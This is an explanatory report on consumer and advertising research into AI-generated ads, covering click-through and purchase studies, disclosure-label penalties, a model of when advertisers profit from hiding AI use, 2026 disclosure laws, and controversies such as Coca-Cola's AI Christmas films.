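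The click rates fit both the faults view and the human-making view, since both predict a penalty for unlabelled pictures that look AI-made. Human-made images that looked artificial could help to distinguish between these views, but only if viewers knew who had made the images. The evidence from these images is also weaker than the raw rates suggest. In the January 2025 analysis of matched groups, the fall in clicks for human-made images was small enough to be due to chance, although BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns* reports that advertisements people took for AI-generated consistently underperformed, even when humans had made them.

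The fall in clicks is a warning for advertisers, but perceived artificiality may not be the whole cause, because nobody randomly assigned which images looked artificial. An image that looks generated may also be cluttered or illustrate the product poorly, and the statistical adjustments may have missed such problems. The raters were also looking for signs of AI, while people reading the news may barely glance at an advertisement.

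### What makes an advertisement look AI-made

People were more likely to think an image was AI-made if it had strong, warm colours, and AI-made images did tend to be warmer and more colourful. Other clues misled them. They associated faces with human work, but the AI-made images had large faces somewhat more often. They also associated visible text with AI, perhaps because image generators at the time often garbled it, but the AI-made images rarely contained any text.

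The researchers found almost no relationship between how much a feature made an image look AI-made and how common it actually was in AI-made images. Across all the features they measured, the correlation was −0.19, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

One finding of *AI in disguise* has since reversed. In the January 2025 version, people were more likely to think that aesthetically pleasing images were human-made, but the February 2026 summary lists high aesthetics as a sign of AI. BestMediaInfo similarly mentions over-polished visuals and strong symmetry, though symmetry had no clear effect in the earlier version. The advice to avoid very saturated colours has stayed the same throughout, so designers can trust it more.

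The main results are also unchanged in the 30 December 2025 version of the *AI in disguise* working paper, which has a new subtitle and a fifth author, Ziqian Ding. MediaCat's account of this version, *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones*, gives the same four click-through rates and again reports no overall difference between AI-made and human-made images.

The researchers also tested whether images from newer generators would still look artificial. They used Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, both from 2024, to make new versions of 48 of the AI-made images. The new versions looked less artificial on average, but their artificiality scores still ranged from about 0.28 to 0.76. According to MediaCat, a later test that included models from 2025 also found that people sometimes noticed the images were AI-generated. Neither test covered the generators released in 2026.

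### Do the clicks lead to sales?

A strange picture might attract clicks from curious people with no interest in the product, which would cost money for an advertiser that pays per click. For campaigns aimed at purchases, the Taboola researchers therefore checked what share of clicks led to a purchase or other desired action. They found no significant difference between AI-made and human-made images, and no sign that an artificial look affected this share.

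This is reassuring, but purchases are much rarer than clicks, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also had no data on the pages people reached after clicking. Someone who clicks on an AI-made picture of a gazebo may then see real photographs before deciding whether to buy, so the ad's image may have little effect on that decision.

Smaller and less experienced advertisers gained more from AI-made images, perhaps because they had less access to good designers. Companies that buy cheap clicks and then show the visitors more profitable advertisements got fewer clicks with AI-made images. These companies test pictures constantly, so their human-made images may already have been unusually effective.

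### When AI makes the whole advertisement

NYU Stern reports that in a 2025 study by Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose, advertisements made entirely by AI drew up to 19% more clicks than advertisements by human experts, while human designs that AI had modified did no better than the originals. Disclosing the use of AI cut clicks by 31.5%.

According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, these figures come from a field test on the Google Display Network, which puts banner advertisements on websites and in apps. Dataïads, a company that sells AI advertising tools, gives the underlying rates in its post *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*.

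| Advertisement | Click-through rate | Compared with the unlabelled human-made one |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made, no label | 3.73% | |
| Fully AI-made, no label | 4.44% | 19% higher |
| AI use disclosed | 2.56% | 31.5% lower |

Both percentages use unlabelled human-made advertisements as the baseline, so the 31.5% does not measure the effect of adding a label to an AI-made advertisement, although headlines imply that it does. If the labelled advertisements would have had a click rate of 4.44% without the label, the label cut their clicks by about 42%. But some of them were AI-modified and would probably have had a lower rate even without the label, so its effect on an average advertisement in the test may lie between 31.5% and 42%.

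The test was also much smaller than Taboola's, with 105,999 views and 4,026 clicks across ten versions of the advertisements. If each version got an equal share of the views, the margin of error for comparing one human-made version with one AI-made version would run from about 5% to 33% more clicks for AI. The advantage is probably real, but 19% is a rough estimate based only on beauty products.

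Lee and colleagues think that AI does badly at modifying existing advertisements because it has to work around somebody else's design. Participants in their laboratory tests found the modified advertisements less realistic, which reduced their intention to buy. When AI created an advertisement from scratch, it could set the composition, colours and style together, and the results produced stronger emotions.

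AI also redesigned the product's packaging in some versions, and The Decoder reports that AI-made advertisements with AI-designed packaging did best. Some of the extra clicks may therefore have come from a more attractive bottle. That is useful if the company plans to sell the new bottle. Otherwise the advertisement shows customers something they can't buy, which is the kind of deception that worries the clothing brands.

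### Choosing pictures by their results

AI can also outperform a designer by producing many pictures for an advertiser to test. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes how Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura tried this approach in an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. Marketers generated background images of nature and removed any that didn't suit the brand. A prediction system learned from field tests which of the remaining images were likely to get clicks.

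The chosen AI images had an average click-through rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's images. A second set of AI images, which the researchers optimised only for beauty, reached 0.78%. More than half of the gap between the best AI images and the designer's seems to come from predicting which images people would click on, rather than from making attractive ones. A designer who could test hundreds of drafts might also improve, but drawing them would take far longer.

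The advantage was much smaller in a follow-up 18 months later. The AI-made images got a rate of 3.38%, about 4% higher than the 3.24% for the company's current human-made campaign. The researchers hadn't retrained the system, so what it had learned was still somewhat useful. The result also shows how much AI's advantage depends on the human-made ads it is compared with.

*Can AI Design a Better Ad?* (Miller, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an image generator on consumers' reactions. In most cases its advertisements did at least as well as those made by people, but they fell short for products that had to surprise viewers to get noticed. This may be because a system that learns from what people liked before has trouble producing something they haven't seen.

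### The Ipsos and Syracuse video test

AI did worse in a 2026 test of television-style advertisements. Ipsos and Syracuse University took ten human-made advertisements for brands such as Cheerios, Fiat and Visa, and had AI make a counterpart to each. As Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough — And That's the Problem* explains, this took several steps:

1. Google's Gemini model studied the original 30-second advertisement and worked out the creative brief that could have produced it, including the audience, the message and the tone.
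2. Gemini used the brief to develop a new concept and a list of shots.
3. OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 turned the list into a film.
4. The researchers rejected films with obvious errors, such as disfigured bodies and awkward eating, but did not edit the ones they kept.

The 3,000 American participants saw the advertisements in a distracting setting meant to resemble normal viewing. Ipsos then calculated two scores based on how well people remember the brand and how the advertisement affects their choices and feelings. Human-made advertisements scored 14% higher on predicted short-term sales effect and 17% higher on predicted long-term effect.

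Most viewers didn't suspect that AI had made the AI-generated advertisements. Ipsos puts the share who did at 25%, as mentioned earlier. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) gives only 13%, and the same share for the human-made advertisements. The two accounts can't both be right, but on either figure, a conscious dislike of AI is unlikely to explain most of the gap. A simpler explanation is that the human-made advertisements were better. Participants found them more entertaining, more unusual and more imaginative.

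They may also have had an unfair advantage. According to Syracuse, the human-made advertisements dated from before 2021, to make sure that nobody had used AI on them. Some participants had probably seen them on television. A familiar advertisement makes it easier to remember the brand, and remembering the brand raises the score. (The date can hardly be right for all ten, since one advertised Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses, which went on sale in 2023.)

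The AI-made films also came from a brief that Gemini had reconstructed from the finished human advertisement. Such a brief may describe what the human team did well and leave out ideas that would have suited an AI-made film better. The human teams could also edit their footage, but nobody could fix a weak scene in the AI version. The test therefore shows what AI could do almost alone in early 2026, rather than what an agency could do with it.

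The test covered only ten pairs of films, a small sample however many people watched them, and the results varied a lot between brands. Both Cheerios films ranked near the top of Ipsos' database. AI also did well for Febreze and Herbal Essences, where it only had to present a problem and a product that solves it. The AI film for Fiat, which needed rebellious humour and a story, was one of the least moving in the test. The human-made Christmas film for the pet shop Chewy was the most effective of all, while the AI version was about average.

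### Eeriness and a reason to use AI

Disclosing that an advertisement was made with AI can change how viewers feel about it as well as whether they click. *Why some AI ads feel creepy while others work* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes two experiments in which Choi and Magee tested emotional video advertisements made with AI. Telling people about the AI could make the advertisements seem eerier and less effective, but the reaction was weaker when people could see why AI belonged in the campaign.

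This supports the faults view's claim that audiences object when the technology doesn't suit the message. It also supports part of the human-making view, because being told who made the film was enough to make viewers find it eerier. Viewers may see an obvious reason for using AI in a film about a dream or an impossible world, but probably not in one about a grandmother's hug.

The reaction may also depend on experience. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a field experiment on virtual influencers, which are computer-generated social media personalities. Among consumers in general, disclosing AI made highly realistic influencers less effective. Among people who had dealt with virtual influencers before, the effect reversed, and the realistic ones drew more engagement than less human-looking ones. This gives some support to the view that objections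 to AI are mostly talk, since it suggests that familiarity can reduce resistance. But people who choose to follow virtual influencers may have liked them from the start.

People can also prefer an advertisement that they recognise as AI-made. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants chose between human advertisements and ones generated by a language model. Preference for the AI advertisements fell by 21.2% when participants correctly identified them, but 50.3% of those who did so still preferred them. The fall may overstate the effect of knowing that an advertisement is AI-made, because the ones people recognised may also have been weaker.

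### Why the results differ

The results differed most by whether the images were labelled as AI-made. Unlabelled AI images performed as well as human-made ones on Taboola and better on Google's network, but labelled ones performed much worse than human-made ones. This agrees with the label experiments on artworks and is the best evidence so far that a label can affect behaviour as well as ratings.

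That counts against the mostly-talk view, which predicts that labels will hardly affect what people do, but it isn't decisive. Clicking on an advertisement is free and there are always others to click on, so somebody reading a news site needs only a slight reason to ignore a banner. Buyers of labelled stock images, by contrast, had a practical need to fill, and bidders in auctions had already agreed to take part. The field test also had no human-made advertisement with a label of its own, such as "designed by a human", so some of the fall could come from extra words distracting people or making the picture look less attractive.

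How well AI-made advertisements perform also depends on their format. A still image has to catch the eye for a moment, while a 30-second film has to hold attention, tell a story and make people remember the brand. Current image generators are also better than the one in the Taboola test, whereas video generators still made errors in 2026 that forced the Ipsos and Syracuse team to try again. Within each format, the performance of AI-made ads varies, and that of the human-made ads they compete with varies just as much.

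Studies of purchase intent don't always agree with studies of clicks. MarketingNews' *Las imágenes publicitarias creadas con IA generan menos intención de compra* (2026) reports that in three experiments, people were less willing to buy after seeing AI-made advertising images than after seeing human-made ones, though the effect depended on the type of product. Stated intentions could exaggerate the penalty, and clicks measure only interest. To settle the question, researchers would need to randomly assign accurate labels in a live campaign and record how much each group spent.

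### When hiding AI pays

If a label reduces clicks, advertisers have a reason to leave it off. Suppose an AI-made advertisement is worth £100 to the company without a label and £70 with an honest one. If the company hides the AI and is found out, the advertisement is worth only £35, because people react to the deception as well as to the AI.

Suppose a company makes £70 if it discloses the AI, £100 if it hides the AI and isn't caught, and £35 if it is caught. If *q* is the chance of being caught, hiding the AI makes £100 × (1 − *q*) + £35 × *q* on average, or £100 − £65*q*. This is more than £70 as long as *q* is below 30 ÷ 65, or about 46%. A company that expects to be caught one time in five would make £87 on average by hiding the AI, £17 more than by disclosing it.

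Whether advertisers gain by hiding their use of AI depends heavily on how much a label puts people off, and the temptation to hide it grows with that dislike. In the Google test, the labelled advertisements got 58% as many clicks as the unlabelled AI-made ones. If a label cut an advertisement's value to 58%, and being caught without one cut it to half of that, or 29%, hiding would be more profitable than labelling unless the chance of being caught exceeded about 59%.

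Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, put the same choice into a mathematical model of a platform such as YouTube. Creators in the model can avoid AI, use it openly or use it secretly. The platform has software that tries to detect AI, and it can fine anyone it catches. Without a fine, the chance of being caught at which hiding stops paying is:

(1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f* × *k*)

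Here *f* is the share of value left after an honest label, and *k* is the share of that remaining value left after being caught. With *f* = 0.7 and *k* = 0.5, the result is the 46% in the example.

But the model assumes that the software is right more than half the time, so a creator with those figures would always disclose. Creators whose audiences are more hostile to AI have more reason to hide it. When the software catches 60% of hidden AI and being caught takes a further 20% off the value, a creator who uses AI will hide it if a label would leave less than about 77% of the value. Those with the most hostile audiences may give up AI altogether, particularly if it saves them little money.

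Wu and colleagues conclude that a platform gains from compulsory disclosure only when AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate. When AI is poor, few people use it successfully, and when it is excellent, labels drive viewers away from good content. As AI improves, the fine for non-disclosure that maximises the platform's profit eventually falls to zero. Compulsory disclosure reduces the amount of unlabelled AI content that reaches viewers, but it always makes creators worse off in total.

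These conclusions concern profit and don't address what viewers are entitled to know. The model also assumes that viewers fully trust anything without a label. But people who learn that many advertisers hide their use of AI may start to doubt every unlabelled picture, including photographs. Honest advertisers would then lose viewers' trust because of other companies' secrecy, and a labelling rule that everyone followed could help them.

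The 50% minimum for detection is probably too high for advertising too. On Taboola, raters thought 41% of the AI-made images were likely or definitely AI-generated, but most readers wouldn't act on a suspicion without proof. An advertiser can also show its images to a few people beforehand and drop the ones that seem artificial, which would raise clicks and lower the risk of exposure.

### Disclosure rules in December 2026

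The laws now in force differ in whom they cover and what they count as AI-made. None in the European Union or the US states requires a visible label on every AI-made advertisement, though China's rules come much closer to doing so.

| Place | What the rule requires | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Under the AI Act, businesses must disclose deepfakes: realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that people could mistake for genuine records of real people, objects, places or events | 2 August 2026 |
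| New York | Advertisers must give a conspicuous notice if they know that an advertisement contains an AI-made performer | 9 June 2026 |
| California | Companies with large AI generators must put hidden marks in the output and let users add a visible label; the law doesn't tell advertisers to use one | 2 August 2026 |
| China | AI services must add visible and hidden labels, people who post AI-made content must declare it, and platforms must check for it | 1 September 2025 |

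A cartoon fox selling breakfast cereal would therefore need no AI notice in New York, and probably none in the European Union, because nobody would mistake it for a real animal. A lifelike AI-made woman eating the cereal would need one in New York. The New York law roughly matches public opinion, since Americans told Gallup they object much more to AI-made people than to AI-made images in general.

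New York's fines, $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, are too small to give companies much more reason to label their advertisements. Suppose a campaign is worth $100,000 without a label, $70,000 with one and $35,000 if exposed. Without a fine, labelling is more profitable once the chance of being caught exceeds 46.2%. A $1,000 fine lowers that threshold to 45.5%. Bad publicity is a much stronger deterrent than the fine, at least for a company the public has heard of.

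Google is adding a section called "How this ad was made" to the information panel for advertisements on Search, YouTube and Discover. It fills in the section automatically when a business uses Google's AI tools. For other advertisements, according to Advertising Law Updates' *Google Adds AI Transparency Features for Ad Placements*, the notice appears if the advertiser says it used AI, so the system relies partly on advertisers' honesty.

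People have to open a menu to see this panel, and most never will. A notice there should reduce clicks far less than the labels in the Google Display Network test, which appeared on the advertisement itself. Far fewer people would also learn that AI made the picture.

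## Campaigns that drew complaints, and what the companies did next

Coca-Cola's AI-made Christmas advertisements drew angry comments in 2024 and 2025, but they did extremely well in audience tests, and the company's sales didn't visibly suffer. In November 2026 the company built its American Christmas campaign around a film made without AI, and did not explain the change in its announcement. Other companies have withdrawn advertisements or promised refunds after complaints involving AI, though the complaints were often about other things too.

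### Coca-Cola's first AI-made Christmas

Coca-Cola's advert "Holidays Are Coming", first shown in 1995, shows a convoy of red trucks covered in lights, and many people treat it as the start of the season. In November 2024 the company released three remakes. According to Forrester, their makers used only AI video generators, such as Runway and Luma Dream Machine. Vadukul, in *Coca-Cola’s Holiday Ads Trade the ‘Real Thing’ for Generative AI*, describes the familiar trucks driving through sleepy towns at night.

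Coca-Cola's AI-generated holiday ad showed the words "Created with Real Magic AI" in small text for a few seconds near the beginning, according to MediaPost's *Not Everyone Hated That AI-Generated Coca-Cola Holiday Ad*. YouTube comments were largely negative, with one person calling the ad "the most soulless commercial possible", and Coca-Cola hid the comments. Artists and people in advertising also criticised the ad on LinkedIn and X.

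System1's panel, which wasn't told that the film was made with AI, gave it 5.9 stars, the maximum. Contempt was the only negative emotion recorded, and only 3% of viewers felt it. But the 1995 original had also scored 5.9 a year earlier, and MediaPost notes that some people may not have realised they were watching a remake. The score may therefore reflect the panel's fondness for the original.

### The second attempt

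Coca-Cola was much more open in 2025. Its press release, *Coca‑Cola Refreshes Givers of the Season, Embraces AI-Powered Storytelling* (2025), described two new AI-made versions of "Holidays Are Coming". One, a 90-second "fantastical" version, was only for the United States. The campaign also included a more traditional film, "A Holiday Memory", about a busy mother getting ready for Christmas.

Some viewers found the AI-made people in Coca-Cola's 2024 films unsettling, so the company's new films mostly showed animals watching the trucks go by. Critics then noticed that the trucks looked different from shot to shot, according to MediaPost's *What Marketers Can Learn From Backlash To Coke AI Ads* (2025).

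Many of the complaints were about money and jobs. One person quoted in Creative Bloq's *What brands can learn from Coca-Cola's terrible AI Christmas ad* asked, "If Coca Cola can't 'afford' to use real artists, who can?!" Others called Pepsi the artists' soda.

Coca-Cola's marketing chief, Manolo Arroyo, told the Wall Street Journal that AI made the work cheaper and cut production time from a year to about a month. The company didn't publish the cost. Jeff Sherman, who runs a marketing agency, told MediaPost that a large Christmas production can easily cost $1 million to $3 million and that AI can cut this by 60–70%. That would save about $2 million on a $3 million film, which is very little for Coca-Cola, so speed may have mattered more.

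In its defence, Coca-Cola stressed that real artists had performed the music. Thakar, its head of generative AI, said humans would always lead the creative work. ElDessouky told Food Dive that the company would "keep going at it" because AI was delivering business results.

### Six measures of one advertisement

The available figures can be used to argue that the public either loved or hated the 2025 film. The social media figures in the table come from Decision Marketing's *Coke AI ad triggers mass debate but most still love it* (2025), Hello Warrant's *Coca-Cola Leads 2025 Christmas Ads Conversation Despite Mixed Reception* (a company blog) and Marketing-Interactive's *Coca-Cola's 2025 AI-driven holiday ad draws mixed reactions* (2025). The last row is based on *Emotional Ads, Classic Characters and AI* (2025) by Zappi, a firm that tests advertisements.

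| Who measured it | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sprout Social, first count | 38,752 social media messages | 61% positive |
| Sprout Social, later count | Nearly 50,000 posts | 37% positive |
| CARMA | Online conversations since the launch | 10% positive, 32% negative |
| Truescope | Online discussions | 94% neutral, 1.5% negative |
| System1 | Reactions of a viewing panel | 5.9 stars, the maximum |
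| Zappi | Consumer tests of Christmas advertisements | Among the year's top performers |

The two Sprout Social figures are hard to reconcile. Even if all of the roughly 11,000 posts added between the counts were negative, the positive share of all posts would have fallen only to about 47%. The firm may have changed its method, or the percentages may leave out neutral posts.

CARMA's negative figure was already 31.4% before the launch, so negative comments barely increased as a share of the conversation. Positive comments fell from 23.8% to 10.2%, while the share of neutral or mixed comments grew. Truescope found that most neutral discussion was about AI in advertising generally, so the film seems to have shifted the conversation from Coca-Cola to technology.

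The audience tests are better evidence of how ordinary viewers reacted, because the testing firms chose whom to ask. Coca-Cola's film scored 5.9 stars. System1's *4 Festive Themes from 2025* puts the 2025 average for American Christmas advertisements at 3.6, and System1's *Re-Airs Reign Supreme in the 2025 Holiday Ad Rankings* places the film second in its American ranking.

However, a maximum score can't show whether the film would have done even better without AI, or whether Coca-Cola needed a new film. Vanessa Chin of System1 told MediaPost that the company could have used the original campaign and avoided the backlash. Sherman thought reusing it would have been even cheaper, but that a brand of Coca-Cola's size can't recycle its past forever.

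### Did Coca-Cola lose sales?

Coca-Cola sold more in the United States in the last three months of 2025, despite raising prices. Durbin (2026), in *Your Coke cost 4% more in North America last quarter*, reports that the United States was among the countries leading a 1% rise in global sales volume. Executives said in the *KO Q4 2025 Earnings Call* that the company had gained market share in North America and that the Coca-Cola brand had grown there.

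This growth rules out a dramatic boycott, but not a smaller loss of sales. Coca-Cola had launched a vanilla Christmas flavour that autumn, and its executives credited the flavour with some of the growth. If the advertisements had reduced sales by half a percent, the new flavour could easily have hidden the loss.

Coca-Cola ran AI-made Christmas films in both 2024 and 2025, so sales growth between those years also can't show how either film affected sales. Comparing Christmas 2026 with Christmas 2025 would be more useful, although prices, flavours and the economy will have changed too.

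### "Enjoy Joy" and the missing explanation

The main film in the 2026 campaign, "Enjoy Joy", shows friends and families preparing food and gathering round the table. It comes in two versions, one aimed at Hispanic Americans. Kelly presented the campaign as a pivot after the backlash, and other reporters drew similar conclusions. Reason Why's *Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad* (2026) reports that the company did not use AI this time after the public's lukewarm response. In *Coca-Cola and Hershey focus on human connection for holidays*, Crawford (2026) connects the return to live action with a growing backlash against AI slop.

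Coca-Cola's announcement, *It's Beginning to Look a Lot Like Coca‑Cola* (2026), doesn't mention AI, whereas the previous year's release advertised it in the headline. Stacy Jackson, a vice-president, said only that people look forward to seeing what the brand does each year, whether traditional or unexpected.

The backlash probably played some part, since only a year earlier ElDessouky had promised to continue. But there are other possible reasons:

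- The subject of the film may have ruled out AI. James Quincey, who was Coca-Cola's chief executive until the end of March 2026, told an Adobe conference that AI still couldn't make all the company's advertisements because people are "incredibly effective" at noticing an artificial human, Marketing-Interactive reports. Owls and sloths avoid that problem, but a family dinner doesn't.
- A different agency was in charge. VML led the 2025 campaign and Ogilvy the 2026 one, though both belong to the same advertising group, WPP.
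- The change was smaller than some headlines suggest. Coca-Cola already had a more traditional film in 2025, so in 2026 it dropped one part of its usual mix.

Coca-Cola has also kept using AI in other campaigns. In June 2026 it sponsored *José vs. Mourinho*, a series of more than 200 AI-powered clips about the football World Cup, which Coca-Cola (2026) promoted as innovative. The company may have concluded that AI suits humorous football clips better than Christmas advertising, which would be roughly in line with Choi's theory about matching AI to the campaign.

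### Four other controversies

#### McDonald's in the Netherlands

In December 2025 McDonald's Netherlands released an AI-made film about everything that goes wrong at Christmas. Its message was that people should hide in a McDonald's until January. Stocktwits' *Coca-Cola And McDonald’s Learn The Hard Way* (2025) gives the film's title as "The most terrible time of the year". People criticised the film's odd-looking characters and rapid cuts, as well as its cynical message, and the company withdrew it within days.

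The production company defended its use of AI and said its team had worked on the film for seven weeks. This mostly attracted more mockery, though it might have helped if people disliked AI-made work mainly because it seemed effortless. The reaction is weak evidence against that explanation, because the people still arguing by then were the least likely to change their minds.

In its statement, McDonald's acknowledged that many customers consider Christmas the most wonderful time of the year and called the episode a lesson in how to use AI. The company therefore gave some weight to both complaints, but there is no way to tell which one determined its response.

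#### The Guess model in Vogue

A Guess advertisement in the August 2025 American edition of Vogue showed a blonde woman modelling the brand's summer clothes. Small print on the page revealed that an agency called Seraphinne Vallora had made her with AI. Pictures of the page spread online, where critics said such images would take work from models and photographers and set an even less attainable standard of beauty for women. Some readers said they would cancel their subscriptions to Vogue.

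The magazine defended itself by saying that this was an advertisement and that no AI-made model had appeared in its own fashion pages. Guess could hardly withdraw a page already in print. The company's share price can't be used to measure the damage, because Guess agreed that same month to a takeover at a fixed price per share, which would have outweighed any effect of one advertisement.

#### Google's letter to an Olympian

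Google's "Dear Sydney" advertisement, broadcast during the 2024 Olympics, is included only for comparison, because AI was its subject. In it, a father asks the chatbot Gemini to help his daughter write a fan letter to the hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. Viewers objected that a child's letter should be in her own words, and Google stopped airing the advertisement during the Olympics, although it had tested well beforehand.

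System1 later retested the Olympic advertisement, and its score had fallen from 4.4 stars to 3.7 in a year, MediaPost reports. Chin takes this as a sign that the novelty of AI wears off quickly. The score could also have fallen because an Olympic advertisement is less exciting without the Olympics, or because people had heard about the controversy.

#### The chocolate factory in Glasgow

In February 2024, families paid up to £35 a ticket for Willy's Chocolate Experience in Glasgow. The organiser had advertised it with pictures of giant sweets and enchanted gardens, without disclosing that they were AI-generated. One picture included the garbled phrase "cartchy tuns". Families arrived to find a nearly empty warehouse with a few props and a small ration of jelly beans. Some parents called the police, and the organiser closed the event partway through its first day and promised refunds.

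These customers had a much more practical complaint than Coca-Cola's critics, because they had paid for something that didn't exist. An illustrator could have painted the same misleading pictures, but AI let a small organiser produce them quickly and for almost nothing. This may be why the Christmas market stallholders in Manchester faced suspicion over their posters, even though their market was real.

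### Selling the absence of AI

In November 2026 the clothing company Levi's released a Christmas film starring Gus, a clay yeti. Karlovitch (2026) reports in *Levi’s claymation holiday campaign celebrates handmade craft amid AI bloat* that each second of animation took four hours to film, which comes to about 240 hours for the 60-second main advertisement. Most viewers can't judge how hard it is to animate clay, but they know 240 hours is a long time, and the effort heuristic suggests that hearing the figure will make them like the film more.

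In 2023 Levi's announced that it would test AI-made models to show its clothes on a wider range of bodies and skin tones. Critics asked why it didn't hire a wider range of people, and the company responded that it wasn't replacing its photo shoots.

It is too early to know whether the Gus campaign has helped sell any jeans, and the sales figures may never show this. Levi's chief executive, Michelle Gass, had said that the company's previous campaign, for back-to-school, brought in less demand than expected. Better Christmas sales might therefore only reflect a recovery from a poor season.

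Prada also chose hand-drawn pictures for its Christmas campaign. Creative Bloq's *Prada's hand-drawn holiday campaign is an utter joy* calls it a sharp lesson for Coca-Cola, but a design website's approval isn't evidence of sales, and the two companies sell very different products. Aerie's popular pledge remains the most encouraging commercial example, although it is weakened by the fact that the brand was already growing fast.

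Crawford cites search data from Spate, which tracks Google, TikTok and Instagram, as a sign that people are turning towards human-made things. Spate rated the popularity of "craft night" and "hand pulled noodles" as medium and "AI slop" as low. These ratings don't show that AI is the reason for any growing interest in handmade things. If anything, the low rating for "AI slop" suggests that the public thinks about the subject less than marketers do.

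Promising never to use AI could still be sensible. In the Columbia experiments, human work seemed more creative to people who had just seen AI-labelled work, so the promise may become more valuable as competitors use more AI. But a brand that makes this promise has much more to lose if a supplier quietly uses AI, and it may have to defend human-made pictures that look artificial.

### AI campaigns that people enjoyed

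In 2022 Heinz asked DALL-E 2 to draw ketchup. Many of the pictures looked like Heinz bottles, and the company used them in a campaign to show that ketchup means Heinz. It then invited the public to suggest other prompts, such as ketchup in space. The pictures were crude by today's standards and people knew that AI had made them, but they generally took the campaign as the joke it was meant to be.

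Like Coca-Cola's Create Real Magic, the campaign gave the public something to play with. But both ran when image generators were new, and a similar idea might bore or annoy people in 2026.

These examples matter because the famous cases are a biased sample. Businesses were already using Meta's tools to make over 15 million advertisements a month, or about 180 million a year. If 100 AI-made advertisements a year caused a scandal, that would be fewer than one in a million. Most of the others are too small for anyone to write about, so the lack of coverage doesn't prove that people liked them. An advertiser therefore can't judge how likely a scandal is from a list of past ones.

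### Why angry comments don't measure lost sales

The first Sprout Social count of Coca-Cola's 2025 film implies about 15,000 messages that weren't positive. If each came from a different person who had drunk one Coke a day and now gave it up for good, Coca-Cola would lose roughly one in 150,000 of the 2.2 billion or so servings of its drinks it sells worldwide each day. Even if another 100 people silently quit for each critic, the loss would be about 0.07%.

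Many critics aren't potential customers. McDonald's made its film for the Netherlands, but much of the criticism came from people abroad, who weren't customers of its Dutch restaurants and so couldn't boycott them. Sherman also points out that social media algorithms can make a small, vocal minority look much larger.

Withdrawing an advertisement does not prove that it cost the company money. McDonald's withdrew its advertisement within days, too early to know much about the effect on sales. Dropping an advertisement is an easy decision when it is a small part of the year's advertising and keeping it running brings more bad publicity every day.

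Counting comments could also miss harm that builds over several years, if people who never post slowly come to see a brand as low-quality. Sherman thinks a smaller or newer company would suffer more than Coca-Cola, which has a century of goodwill. That is plausible, but small companies also get far less attention when they make a bad advertisement.

### What would have upset people anyway?

One way to learn from these cases is to ask which complaints would remain if people had made the same advertisements without AI.

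| Case | Complaints that might remain | Complaints that depend on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola | Changes to a much-loved film, inconsistent trucks | A rich company avoiding paying artists, a "soulless" film about togetherness |
| McDonald's | A gloomy view of Christmas | The look of the generated characters |
| Guess | An unattainable standard of beauty | A software product taking a model's job |
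| Google | An adult taking over a child's letter | A machine putting a child's admiration into words |
| Glasgow | An event that looked nothing like the pictures | Very few |

Nearly 20 years ago, Coca-Cola dropped its Christmas truck advertisement to try something new, and viewers protested until the company brought it back, according to Realtid's *Coca-Cola försökte skrota världens mest älskade julreklam* (2026). No AI was involved. Some of the anger at the AI-generated versions in 2024 and 2025 may likewise have come from people who didn't want the advertisement changed at all.

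The complaints in the right-hand column support the human-making view, and they were strongest when a company used AI to talk about human warmth. Complaints continued after Coca-Cola improved its film, but the improved version had faulty trucks, so nobody has yet seen how critics would respond to a flawless one. Among customers, the best-documented demand for refunds came from the parents in Glasgow, who would have been just as angry if an illustrator had drawn the sweets.

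## Whether the reaction carries over to writing, music, games and video

The penalty clearly carries over to writing, where readers rate the same story or poem lower when they think AI wrote it. In music, some experiments find a penalty and others find none, and there is less evidence on games and video. Whether an AI-made picture lowers trust in the article, product or person beside it is a separate question, because a reader could dislike a generated illustration and still believe the article.

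### Stories and poems

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, is the most thorough test of whether the reaction carries over to fiction and poetry. It reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people, run between March 2023 and June 2024. In a typical experiment, each person read a single passage by ChatGPT. The researchers told some readers that AI had written it and others that it came from "a participant in a prior study".

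Labelling creative writing as AI-generated lowered readers' ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The drop was about 12% in Malecki's picture experiment, but the human label there came with an artist's biography. In the writing study, Raj and colleagues usually compared AI with an anonymous stranger, so a famous name can't explain their result. Side-by-side comparison can't explain it either, since most readers saw only one passage and one label.

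The researchers tried many ways to change the penalty, but almost none worked reliably. The penalty didn't clearly change when people first read about AI's emotional abilities, or when they judged a passage on its artistry rather than its objective quality. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture increased the penalty in one experiment, but two repeats found no such effect. The penalty was also smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment, but not in the next. Without the later experiments, the team would have reported two effects that probably aren't real.

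Sharing credit with AI didn't help writers either. In the last experiment, 1,572 people read prize-winning stories from a *Writer's Digest* competition. Calling a story AI-written lowered its appeal score by 0.393 points, and saying a person had written it using AI lowered it by 0.390. But in the Columbia team's experiments, joint human-AI paintings scored between all-human and all-AI ones. One guess is that readers assume an author who uses AI lets it write the sentences, while they can more easily imagine a painter doing part of the work.

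In one of the 16 experiments, 864 people were also asked whether they would give up a 10-cent bonus to read another passage. The AI label made no significant difference, which matches what Abel and Johnson found when they charged readers for the end of a story. But this only weakly supports their finding, because the label also had little clear effect on the passage's appeal in the 864-person experiment.

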